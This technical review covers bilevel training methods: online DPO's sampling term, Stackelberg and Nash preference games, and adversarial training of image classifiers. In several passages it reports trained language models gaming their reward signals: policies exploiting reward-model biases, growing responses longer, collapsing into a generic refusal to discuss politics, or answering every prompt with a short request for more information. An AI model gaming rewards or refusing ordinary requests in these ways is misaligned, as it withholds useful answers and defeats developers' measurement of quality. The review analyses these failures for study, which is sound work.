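The average of ∇F is the DPO gradient. The rest of the gradient is the sampling term, which is the response term of the bilevel problem. Offline DPO and ordinary iterative DPO both omit the sampling term. Offline DPO computes the DPO gradient on stored pairs, while iterative DPO computes it on pairs from a recent policy.

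F is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right label, and strongly negative when it confidently predicts the wrong one. The sampling term therefore shifts probability toward responses that tend to appear in pairs with predictable labels. Ding and colleagues interpret this as an incentive for diverse pairs and efficient exploration. But in the earlier example, where annotators chose A over B 90% of the time, this term lowers A's share from 90% to 75%.

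A constructed example with three responses shows the kind of diversity the term can produce. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference model produces each response equally often, β is 1, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The optimal policy for these rewards produces the best response 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. It correctly predicts how often annotators prefer each response in every pair, so the DPO gradient is zero.

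The sampling term is nonzero there. Pairs that include the best response have an average log-probability of −0.636, because the best response is often paired with a copy of itself, which makes the label a coin flip. The average for the worst response is −0.448, because it is usually paired with the best one and loses 88% of those comparisons. The overall average is −0.613, so the sampling term makes the best response less likely and the worst one more likely.

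| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average log-probability of the labels, J | True reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true rewards | 67% | 24% | 9% | −0.613 | 1.31 |
| Nearby peak of J | 60% | 23% | 17% | −0.598 | 1.28 |
| Limit without the middle response | 75% | 0% | 25% | −0.590 | 0.96 |

Iterative DPO would stay at the policy in the top row, while the full gradient leads away from it. J is even higher in the bottom row. The policy there no longer produces the middle response, whose comparisons are harder to predict, and it produces the worst response with probability one quarter.

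The same thing happens whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class is rich enough to include the true-reward policy. The DPO gradient is zero at that policy for any choice of pairs, so only the sampling term can move the policy away. The sampling term also tends to favor uninformative comparisons, because a label is most informative about the gap between two different responses when its outcome is uncertain. With a restricted policy class or other kinds of preferences, the sampling term could help or hurt.

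A designer can keep the substitution and change the leader's goal. *Self-Exploring Language Models* does this with a bilevel objective that leads the policy to explore responses with potentially high rewards. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead assume that each preference probability may be off by up to ρ, and optimize for the worst case. This adds a penalty equal to ρ times the average gap between the implied rewards of the two responses. The penalty is meant to protect against bad labels, but it also weakens the incentive to produce predictable pairs, since those have the largest gaps.

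The example also shows that J can have more than one peak, so it is hard to guarantee that training finds the highest one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove that J is concave if β times the distance from the starting parameters stays below about 0.174. Under their assumptions, this condition covers only policies whose implied preference probabilities all lie between 41% and 59%.

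The proposed remedy is a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ πθ), the reverse of the usual direction. This penalty grows without limit if the policy stops producing something that the reference model produces, so it rules out the bottom row of the table. With a large enough weight, the objective has a single peak within a bounded region around the starting point. The proof covers policies that are log-linear in fixed features, which is similar to training only a language model's last layer. The proof guarantees convergence on the penalized version of J, so the mismatch between predicting labels well and having a good policy remains.

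### SAIL's experiments

Ding and colleagues tested three variants, each of which mixes new material into DPO training on a fixed dataset:

- DDP keeps the dataset's responses but lets the current policy supply some of the labels.
- DPP adds responses that the policy generates and labels itself.
- DPR adds responses from the policy but takes their labels from a separate reward model.

DPP and DPR include the sampling term at a reduced weight of 0.2 or 0.3, and they draw about 30% of their pairs from the policy. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's preferred one. Compared with DPO on a model with half a billion parameters, DDP raised the win rate by 3.9 points and training time by 12%, DPP by 11.6 points and 86%, and DPR by 11.4 points and 189%. The table shows the results for two larger models. MT-Bench is a set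 of 80 multi-turn questions with scores out of 10.

| Method | Phi-3 (3.8B), win rate | Llama-3 (8B), win rate | Phi-3, MT-Bench | Llama-3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement over iterative RLHF methods, but the main baseline is offline DPO. Ding and colleagues chose not to focus on iterative DPO and PPO because they require more compute. The comparison with DPO therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the sampling term and how much from fresh responses. DPP could become unstable when the weight on its added gradient exceeded 0.4.

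Labels from the policy itself create another incentive to be predictable. If the policy labels a pair according to its own implied preferences, the DPO gradient averages to zero, because the predictions already match the labels. The rest of the gradient pushes the policy toward confident predictions, whether or not people would agree with them. DDP's results fit this account. It widened the gap between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected dataset responses more than the other variants did, which Ding and colleagues suspect is overfitting. But on Phi-3, its responses scored lower on average than the starting model's under a separate reward model, 1,473 against 1,508.

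SAIL's lead was smaller when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison. Across four combinations of model and dataset, its win rate was 1 to 4 points above DPO's, while their version with the extra penalty was 3 to 19 points higher than DPO's. Win rates understate SAIL's result on Phi-3, where it tied far more often than DPO and lost only 25% of comparisons, while DPO lost 74%.

It is unclear whether these experiments include the sampling term. As written, Wu and colleagues' algorithm differentiates the loss on a batch of pairs the policy has already produced, which gives only the DPO gradient and the gradient of the penalty. Their convergence proof, however, assumes an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

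### Fresh pairs without the sampling term

Later studies suggest that online training can work well without the sampling term. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the ordinary DPO loss and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates the pairs. On the Math500 benchmark, the starting model solved 47.4% of problems and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Updating the generator at every step gave 58.7%, and every 100 steps gave 58.9%. For instruction following, fully online DPO increased the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark by 56.6% relative to offline DPO. Online DPO therefore needs pairs from a fairly recent policy, but it can work without a gradient term for how the policy selects them.

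*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also finds that on-policy DPO outperforms off-policy DPO, and attributes this to coverage, which is how well the sampled responses represent those a good policy would produce. It proves that a sampler designed in advance can make training converge in two rounds, so carefully chosen data can replace some of the resampling. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes drawing the pairs from samplers that mix the current policy with the reference model.

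The advantage of online training can also depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a protein structure prediction task, using TM-score, a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 labels, the two methods scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many labels it had. The test used a single protein and five random seeds.

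Offline training can do better than online training when the labels come from a flawed reward model. In *CroCo*'s (2026) comparison on Danish-language tasks, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. Offline DPO uses the same reward model only once, to label the dataset, so the policy cannot search for its errors. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem, in which responses grew longer because their reward model favored length.

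Repeated rounds can be unstable even when the labels are accurate. Chen and colleagues analyze a loop based on identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, and find similar behavior for DPO. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, and all the pairs come from the current policy. With a fixed reference model, the policy oscillates if the KL penalty's weight is below about 0.17. If the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy after every round, the policy oscillates at any weight. When preferences instead form a strong, consistent ranking, replacing the reference model after every round eventually moves all the probability to the top response.

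Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found that updating the reference model helped in their math experiments. Keeping it fixed made it more likely that responses would become very short and performance would drop. Their training runs were finite and took small gradient steps, whereas the theory describes the long run and assumes that the policy reaches its exact optimum in every round. However, the variety of the model's next-token choices did fall sharply in all their online math runs, and a bonus for variety did not reliably prevent this.

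## Preference games in which one policy moves first

No scalar reward can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some methods therefore drop the reward model and train a policy to win comparisons against an opponent. The result depends on whether the opponent receives the policy's response before generating its own.

### Three answers to a preference cycle

Pásztor and colleagues construct a cycle in majority preferences from people whose individual rankings are consistent. From best to worst, one group ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Suppose these groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population. Then 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

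A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives B the highest score, because B wins most often overall. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, A scores highest instead, and if it has none between B and C, C scores highest. Without a KL penalty, the policy then always produces the highest-scoring response.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. It looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. This is effectively a zero-sum game, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium. With three equal groups, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. With the shares above, it produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

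In the sequential game, the leader gives one response and the follower replies with the one that beats it. C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Against these replies, the leader wins 40% of comparisons with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it chooses A.

| Method | Responses produced | Win rate if the opponent replies without seeing the response | Win rate if the opponent sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
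| Scalar reward, all pairs equally common | Always B | 35% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% | 34.5% |
| Sequential game | Always A | 40% | 40% |

Moving first does not by itself lower the leader's win rate. In the Nash objective, one policy already commits to its probabilities while another optimizes against them, and in a zero-sum game this gives the same value as simultaneous play. The sequential game differs because the follower sees the leader's actual response, so the leader gains nothing by randomizing. Pásztor and colleagues note that a standard Stackelberg follower would see only the leader's policy.

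The sequential game gives a deterministic answer, which is useful where consistency matters. Munos and colleagues prefer a mixture because it reflects the diversity of the population. They also point out that the Nash proportions shift smoothly as the groups change in size, while the RLHF solution can jump from one response to another. The sequential leader has the same weakness, because its answer would switch from A to B if the first two groups swapped sizes. A KL penalty on the leader makes this switch more gradual.

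Both games depend on a preference model. Munos and colleagues argue that it is less sensitive than a reward model to which policy generated the training pairs, because it evaluates each pair directly. But it may need more labels. Formenti and colleagues compare the two models in a simple case where a scalar reward is correct and annotators label every pair of K responses equally often. The bound on the preference model's error is larger by a factor of about √K, because a reward model can combine information about each response from all its comparisons.

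### How the sequential game works

Pásztor and colleagues call their method Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF). The leader π writes a response y to the prompt x, and the follower ω sees both and writes y′. The leader maximizes, and the follower minimizes, the average of

p(y preferred to y′ | x) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where τ_L and τ_F set the strength of each player's KL penalty. For a given response y, the follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for y′ is the probability that people prefer it to y. Its best response is

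ω*(y′ | x, y) = ω_ref(y′ | x, y) · exp(p(y′ preferred to y | x)/τ_F) / Z(x, y).

The leader's policy does not appear in this formula. The follower needs a good reply to each possible response, and that reply doesn't depend on how often the leader produces the response. This is the main argument that having one policy move first makes training more stable. If neither policy could see the other's response, an opponent facing a leader that favored A would learn to produce C, the leader would then switch to B, the opponent would switch to A, and so on around the cycle.

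Because the follower's rule is fixed, the leader's problem also reduces to ordinary RLHF. Formenti and colleagues derive the exact reward for a general version of the game. For SLHF, this reward is −τ_F log Z(x, y), which is low when the follower has a strong reply. The proof by Pásztor and colleagues uses only the leader's win rate against the follower. It omits the follower's KL cost, but the difference disappears as τ_F approaches zero.

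τ_F determines how strong a reply the leader faces. In the example above, if the follower's reference policy produces all three responses equally often, A has the highest reward when τ_F is below about 0.47, and B does above that. A heavily penalized follower replies almost at random, so the leader does best with the response that wins most often on average.

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both players together but gives the follower larger steps, as in other two-timescale methods. It can use the direct gradient because the game is zero-sum. For policies stored as tables of probabilities, the average of the policies over training converges to the equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues left open whether an algorithm for this game could guarantee that the final policies also converge. Formenti and colleagues later proved that they do for a mirror-descent version, in which each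 player's error shrinks at a geometric rate.

Simultaneous play can have similar guarantees. Munos and colleagues proved that the final policy of their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to the regularized Nash equilibrium, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves final-policy convergence for another mirror-descent method. The theory therefore does not show that stability requires one player to move first. The guarantees also do not extend to neural networks. SLHF has a practical advantage over Nash-MD because it needs only two ordinary responses per prompt, while Nash-MD trains against a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies, which takes a lot of computation to sample from.

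To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues use one language model for both roles. It receives only the user's prompt when it acts as leader, and also the leader's response and an instruction to improve it when it acts as follower. The ratio of the two step sizes, κ, becomes a weight on the follower's part of a shared loss, so the players compete for the same parameters. In a test on a model with half a billion parameters, raising κ from 1 to 5 increased the follower's win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 80.6%, but lowered the leader's from 76.1% to 72.3%. Both did worse at κ = 10 than at κ = 5.

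### Using the follower to refine answers

The trained follower can also improve answers after deployment. A user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another, which the follower writes with the first as input. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups and a user whose favorite is A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. With SLHF, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves to the next answer in the cycle each time.

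Drawing from the Nash policy without repeating an answer is simpler and also gives 67% and 100%, so the advantage comes from avoiding repeats. When the groups are 40%, 35% and 25% of users, the follower replies to A with C, after which 65% of users have seen their favorite. Replying with B would have raised this to 75%. The follower chooses C because most users prefer it to A, although only 25% rank it first.

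For their main experiments, Pásztor and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of responses on five qualities. They trained a separate reward model for each quality and treated the five models as annotators with equal votes. The votes on length and complexity went to shorter and simpler responses. For 57% of held-out prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained at least one cycle. The reward models agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some cycles may come from model error.

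The experiments compared SLHF with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that stands in for RLHF, and with a version of Nash-MD for neural networks. The table shows how often the preference model favored the first response in each comparison, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model.

| Comparison | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader vs. RLOO | 61.3% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Leader vs. Nash-MD | 50.3% | 37.7% | 36.2% |
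| Follower vs. Nash-MD | 59.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| Follower vs. leader | 60.5% | 68.7% | 68.8% |

The leader matches the Nash policy only at the smallest size and clearly loses at the other two. At those two sizes the follower roughly ties with the Nash policy, but it needs two generations to produce its answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that tuning κ could narrow the gap, and report that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped. In a smaller comparison by Formenti and colleagues, the SLHF leader beat the Nash policy 54.9% of the time at 1.5B. That comparison used 63 training steps instead of 1,500 or more, and a separate language model judged the answers instead of the preference model used in training. So it is still unclear which method gives the better first answer.

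The wins over RLOO are weak evidence against RLHF because the smallest RLOO model had collapsed into repeating a generic refusal to discuss politics. Such a refusal can score well because the preference model rewards short, simple responses. SLHF failed in a similar way at 1.5B with κ = 1, when both roles reached an 85% win rate over the starting model by answering every prompt with a short request for more information.

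There is better evidence that training a follower teaches it to improve answers. At 0.5B, the preference model favored the SLHF follower's revision of a Nash-MD answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% for Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers and 40.3% for RLOO's revisions of its own. Most of the benefit came from the first revision. In one evaluation, SLHF and the starting model each produced the same number of answers, and the best one was used for each quality. SLHF's win rate was 73.8% with one answer, 77.3% with two and 76.5% with five.

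Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project, but did not compare it with a Nash baseline. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 8.8% for the starting model, 33.4% for a DPO version, 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. But on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below both the leader (71.7%) and the starting model (67.5%). The starting model dropped to 59.9% when given the follower's prompt, so the refinement format probably causes much of the follower's lower score.

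### A follower that changes the preference data

In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), the follower is an adversary that distorts the preference data. Chu and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, use DPO's implied rewards to compute a gap for each labeled pair, defined as the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. DPO maximizes the average of log σ(gap). In SGPO, the leader chooses a policy, and the follower then shifts the distribution of gaps to make this average as low as possible. The new distribution must stay inside a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, so the follower can move the gaps by at most ε on average.

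Chu and colleagues state that SGPO's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for a given distribution of gaps, is at most 2ε anywhere in the ball around its own gaps. For DPO's regret they give a lower bound of δ − 2ε, where δ is the distance between DPO's gaps and the target distribution, so DPO's regret would grow in proportion to the shift. They acknowledge that this lower bound can vanish without an additional stability assumption.

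The contrast with DPO is weaker than these bounds suggest. Chu and colleagues also show that if gaps can take any value, the follower lowers the leader's objective by exactly ε, whatever the policy. SGPO's objective is then DPO's minus a constant, so the two have the same solutions. Suppose every gap is 2 and ε is 0.01. Moving every gap down by 0.01 lowers the objective by only 0.0012, but moving one gap in 10,000 down by 100 lowers it by 0.0098. By moving fewer gaps further, the follower can bring the reduction arbitrarily close to 0.01.

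Another problem is that the definition of regret, read literally, gives every policy zero regret, because the average of log σ(gap) does not depend on the policy once the distribution of gaps is fixed. This makes the upper bound trivial and contradicts any positive lower bound.

The practical algorithm, SSAPO, limits the range of the gaps so that the follower's best response can depend on the policy. It computes a worst-case distribution and uses it to weight the training pairs. As written, however, the algorithm multiplies each pair's loss by the sum of that pair's weights, which must equal one, so the DPO loss is unchanged. Chu and colleagues also describe an optional penalty that pulls each gap toward its worst-case value, which could affect training.

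SSAPO started with 2,000 human-labeled pairs and labeled more data itself over three rounds. Mistral-7B trained with SSAPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone and 15.4% for an earlier self-labeling method. With ε set to zero, which removes the adversary, SSAPO still reached 19.8%, so most of its gain over DPO did not come from the adversary.

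To test robustness directly, Chu and colleagues flipped a quarter of the human labels. Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, but Llama-3-8B's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as regularization. The ten-point gain could also mean that results vary between runs by more than the effect of ε.

### A follower that looks for disagreement

Formenti and colleagues use the order of moves to find mistakes in preference models. In their disagreement game, the follower's objective is to maximize the variance of an ensemble's predictions, and the leader's is to keep it low. The ensemble had five members trained on separate data, and a larger language model judged which response was really better.

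Variance predicted error moderately well. The ensemble's average prediction differed from the judge's verdict on 24.3% of held-out comparisons, and on 40.6% of the tenth with the highest variance.

The choice of signal matters more once a follower optimizes it. Closeness of the ensemble's average prediction to 50% identified errors better than variance did, with a 47.5% error rate in the tenth of cases closest to 50%. But the follower could maximize this measure by copying the leader's response, since every model gives two identical responses a 50% chance each of being preferred. Copying earns no reward under variance, which is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

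Training the leader also seems to keep the follower's responses more useful. When Formenti and colleagues froze the leader, the follower satisfied all the instructions in 28.3% of IFEval prompts, compared with 35.1% when both players trained. They suggest that a follower can exploit quirks of a fixed leader at the expense of following instructions. The trained leader won 50.7% of comparisons with the SLHF leader, although its objective did not include being preferred. That comparison did not include the starting model, so it is unclear how much of the leader's quality came from the game.

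Formenti and colleagues measured how well the game finds errors by flagging every pair whose variance was higher than that of 90% of pairs from the untrained policies. Training raised the share of generated pairs that were flagged from 10% to 33.7%, and the share that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%.

These figures count errors per generated pair, but human labels usually cost more than generation. Among flagged pairs, 29.7% of those from the trained policies were errors, compared with about 44% of those from the untrained policies, calculated from the figures above. Among all pairs, the rates were 19.4% and 34.3%. A developer with a fixed labeling budget might therefore find more errors by generating many pairs from the untrained policies and labeling those with the highest variance. The trained policies could still be worth using if the errors they find matter more. Testing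 this would require retraining the preference models on both sets of labels and comparing the results, which Formenti and colleagues leave to future work.

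## Adversarial training of image classifiers

A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against such changes by training the classifier on images that an attacker has altered. The classifier leads by committing to its weights θ, and the attacker then picks a perturbation η for each image. Training on a single objective can lose something even though this game looks zero-sum, because the loss that developers train on differs from the error they care about, and the attacker they train against only approximates the real one.

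### From classification error to cross-entropy

The defender's problem is to choose weights that minimize the average, over images x with true class y, of

max over allowed η of [1 if the classifier mislabels x + η, otherwise 0].

Under the most common rule, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. The quantity in brackets is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither player can use it to improve.

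*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) therefore replaced the error with a smooth loss for both players. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The paper's attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that increase this loss, moving the perturbation back inside the allowed range after each one. The classifier then takes a gradient step to lower the loss on the altered image. Because both players use the same loss, the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed when it computes its gradient, provided the perturbation is the exact, unique worst case.

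### Why the attacker needs a different objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is the right loss for the defender but the wrong one for the attacker. A classifier makes a mistake only if it gives some other class at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Dividing the loss by 0.69 therefore gives an upper bound on the error. If the defender lowers this bound to 0.2, at most 20% of the altered images are misclassified. But the attacker can raise the bound while the error stays at zero.

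Their example compares two outputs that an attacker might be able to produce. The numbers below are for 10 classes and a shift of 0.01.

| Output | True class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Yes |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | No |

An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy may pick a perturbation that spreads the probability almost evenly over all the classes but leaves the true one slightly ahead. This attack fails because the classifier's prediction is still correct, yet it can have a higher loss than one that causes a misclassification. The problem grows with the number of classes because the loss of an almost even spread also grows, reaching about 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

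The mismatch has a simple form. Let M_j be the score (logit) of wrong class j minus the score of the true class. The classifier errs when the largest M_j is positive, whereas cross-entropy equals

log(1 + the sum of exp(M_j) over all wrong classes).

An attacker can raise this sum by making many wrong classes slightly more plausible, but it needs only one of them to score above the correct class. With two classes there is only one M_j, so both objectives have the same solution. With ten, the sum is between one and nine times its largest term, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy reaches a largest margin within log 9, or about 2.2, of the best one. An exact cross-entropy attack can therefore fail only on images where the best attack would raise a wrong class above the correct one by less than 2.2.

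Robey and colleagues also construct a classifier for which maximizing cross-entropy misses a successful attack. It has two inputs and three classes, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly picks the first class. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. Maximizing cross-entropy moves it straight up to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. Moving it diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. Cross-entropy is lower after this successful attack (0.92) than after the failed one (0.97).

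### The bilevel version and its algorithm

The proposed remedy gives each player its own objective. The defender minimizes cross-entropy on the altered image, and the attacker chooses the perturbation that maximizes the largest M_j. The attacker's objective exactly restates its original problem, because if the largest achievable M_j is positive, the perturbation that achieves it causes a mistake, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does.

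The attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), works in three steps:

1. For each wrong class j, start a separate perturbation and take T gradient steps that raise M_j, moving back into the allowed range after each step.
2. Compare the final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest one.
3. In training, compute the cross-entropy on that altered image and update the classifier's weights to lower it.

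BETA takes ten gradient steps for each of the nine wrong classes, or 90 per image, compared with 10 for the standard attack. The number of steps rises in proportion to the number of wrong classes, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would require almost 10,000 per image.

The change can also make the defender's gradient wrong. Once the players' objectives differ, the envelope theorem no longer guarantees that the response term is zero, but the algorithm still leaves it out by holding the perturbation fixed when it computes the gradient. In the three-class example, suppose training slightly increases the weight on x₁ in the third class's score. With the perturbation fixed, the defender's loss rises at a rate of 0.26. The true rate is 0.17, because the attacker's best perturbation also changes.

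This error is probably smaller for images. When the change to each pixel is limited separately, many pixels of the best perturbation sit at the limit and stay there after a small change in the weights. The error also shrinks if one wrong class holds nearly all the remaining probability, because the two objectives then almost agree. BETA thus gives the defender a better follower but doesn't solve the full leader-follower problem.

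### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a ResNet-18 network. They were especially interested in robust overfitting, a problem in standard adversarial training that Rice and colleagues described in 2020. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving.

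The table shows test accuracy at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and at the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are variants of standard training. TRADES balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to misclassified images. The number after each method's name is the number of attack steps used in training, counted per class for BETA. The two right-hand columns show the lowest accuracy under any of the five test attacks, since every successful attack is a real failure.

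| Training method | Clean images, last | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | Lowest of five attacks, best | Lowest of five attacks, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.4% | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 | 77.2% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 | 86.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.3% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
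| BETA, 20 | 81.7% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Under the 10-step attack, standard training loses 6.8 points between its best and last checkpoints, while BETA training with ten steps loses 0.3. But a developer can avoid this loss by keeping the best checkpoint. This early stopping cuts BETA's lead on the lowest-of-five measure from 4.7 points to 0.7, and puts standard training a point ahead under the 10-step attack. Robey and colleagues accept that the methods perform comparably with early stopping. BETA's main practical advantage is then that the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. It is also slightly more accurate on clean images, but its attack takes nine times as much computation.

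The same experiments roughly measure how much the shared loss weakens the attacker. The best PGD-trained checkpoint classifies 46.7% of images correctly under 10-step PGD and 43.6% under 10-step BETA. BETA, the margin attack, therefore has a success rate about 3 percentage points higher, though part of that gain may come from making nine attempts instead of one.

Robustness tests already used attackers with their own objective. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks, one of which (APGD-T) targets one wrong class at a time, like BETA. On nine leading models, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took a fifth of the time on average. APGD-T alone did equally well or very slightly better on all nine.

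Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong surrogate. Their results are consistent with that, but the argument about upper bounds does not explain the overfitting. A weak attacker should be equally weak on training and test images, whereas robust overfitting is a growing gap in robustness between the two. BETA training also uses far more attack steps, so it would help to know whether standard training with nine restarts per image overfits as much.

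Other explanations start from the data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is severe when the attacker can change pixels by up to 8/255 but much weaker at 2/255, and attributes it to how the classifier uses features shared by several classes. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds the same decline in a related method whose adversary shifts the whole data distribution, and attributes it to a failure to account for statistical error. Other possible causes are memorization of hard training examples and sharply curved loss surfaces. These explanations fit the gap in performance between training and test images more naturally than a weak attacker does, though they could both be true.

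Some remedies, such as averaging the weights over the course of training, do not change the shared loss. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than 20 methods to train the same ResNet-18 architecture without extra data. Standard PGD training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Weight averaging raised this to 50.5% with almost no extra computation, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.4% to 82.4%.

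### Single-step attackers and catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step attacks make training several times slower, so developers have long looked for a follower that needs less computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a classifier trained with FGSM had 42.6% accuracy against 10-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 1.5% at its last, when it still classified 94% of FGSM-altered images correctly.

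In catastrophic overfitting, the single-step attack used in training stops working. The classifier becomes more robust to that attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Robust overfitting is a slower decline that affects only test images.

As a constructed example, suppose that shifting an image by δ/255 in the direction of the gradient changes the loss by δ(8 − δ)/16, for δ between 0 and 8. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is no higher than at the start. An attack with steps of 2 reaches δ = 4, where the loss is 1 point higher. A classifier can therefore resist FGSM by curving its loss surface, even though smaller perturbations remain harmful. In the earlier example of unrolling, one step underestimated the follower's response by a fixed amount, but here the leader's training can make the estimate worse, and doing so lowers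 the training loss.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse in ordinary FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a pass through the training data). Saving the model more often showed that most of the fall took only 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step and multi-step attacks also fell from 0.82 to zero.

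Pan then compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from the same training run, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but reduced robustness by 69% to 77%, so gradient descent on that loss would do almost nothing to restore the robust weights. A developer who watched only the loss would see nothing wrong, and a slightly stronger test would not help much either. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% as the model collapsed, because the surface near each image had become too flat for short attacks to make progress.

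One possible repair for the drift is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under 10-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its previous best. Pan applied this to a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%. Resetting one of these runs at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, so 10-step PGD is useful mainly for deciding when to reset.

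A reset that comes slightly late can fail. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset in one run came an epoch later, after the average had drifted, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average collapses too. Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run of the underlying method, robustness on the test set disappeared while held-out accuracy stayed high, so the reset rule could not have detected the failure.

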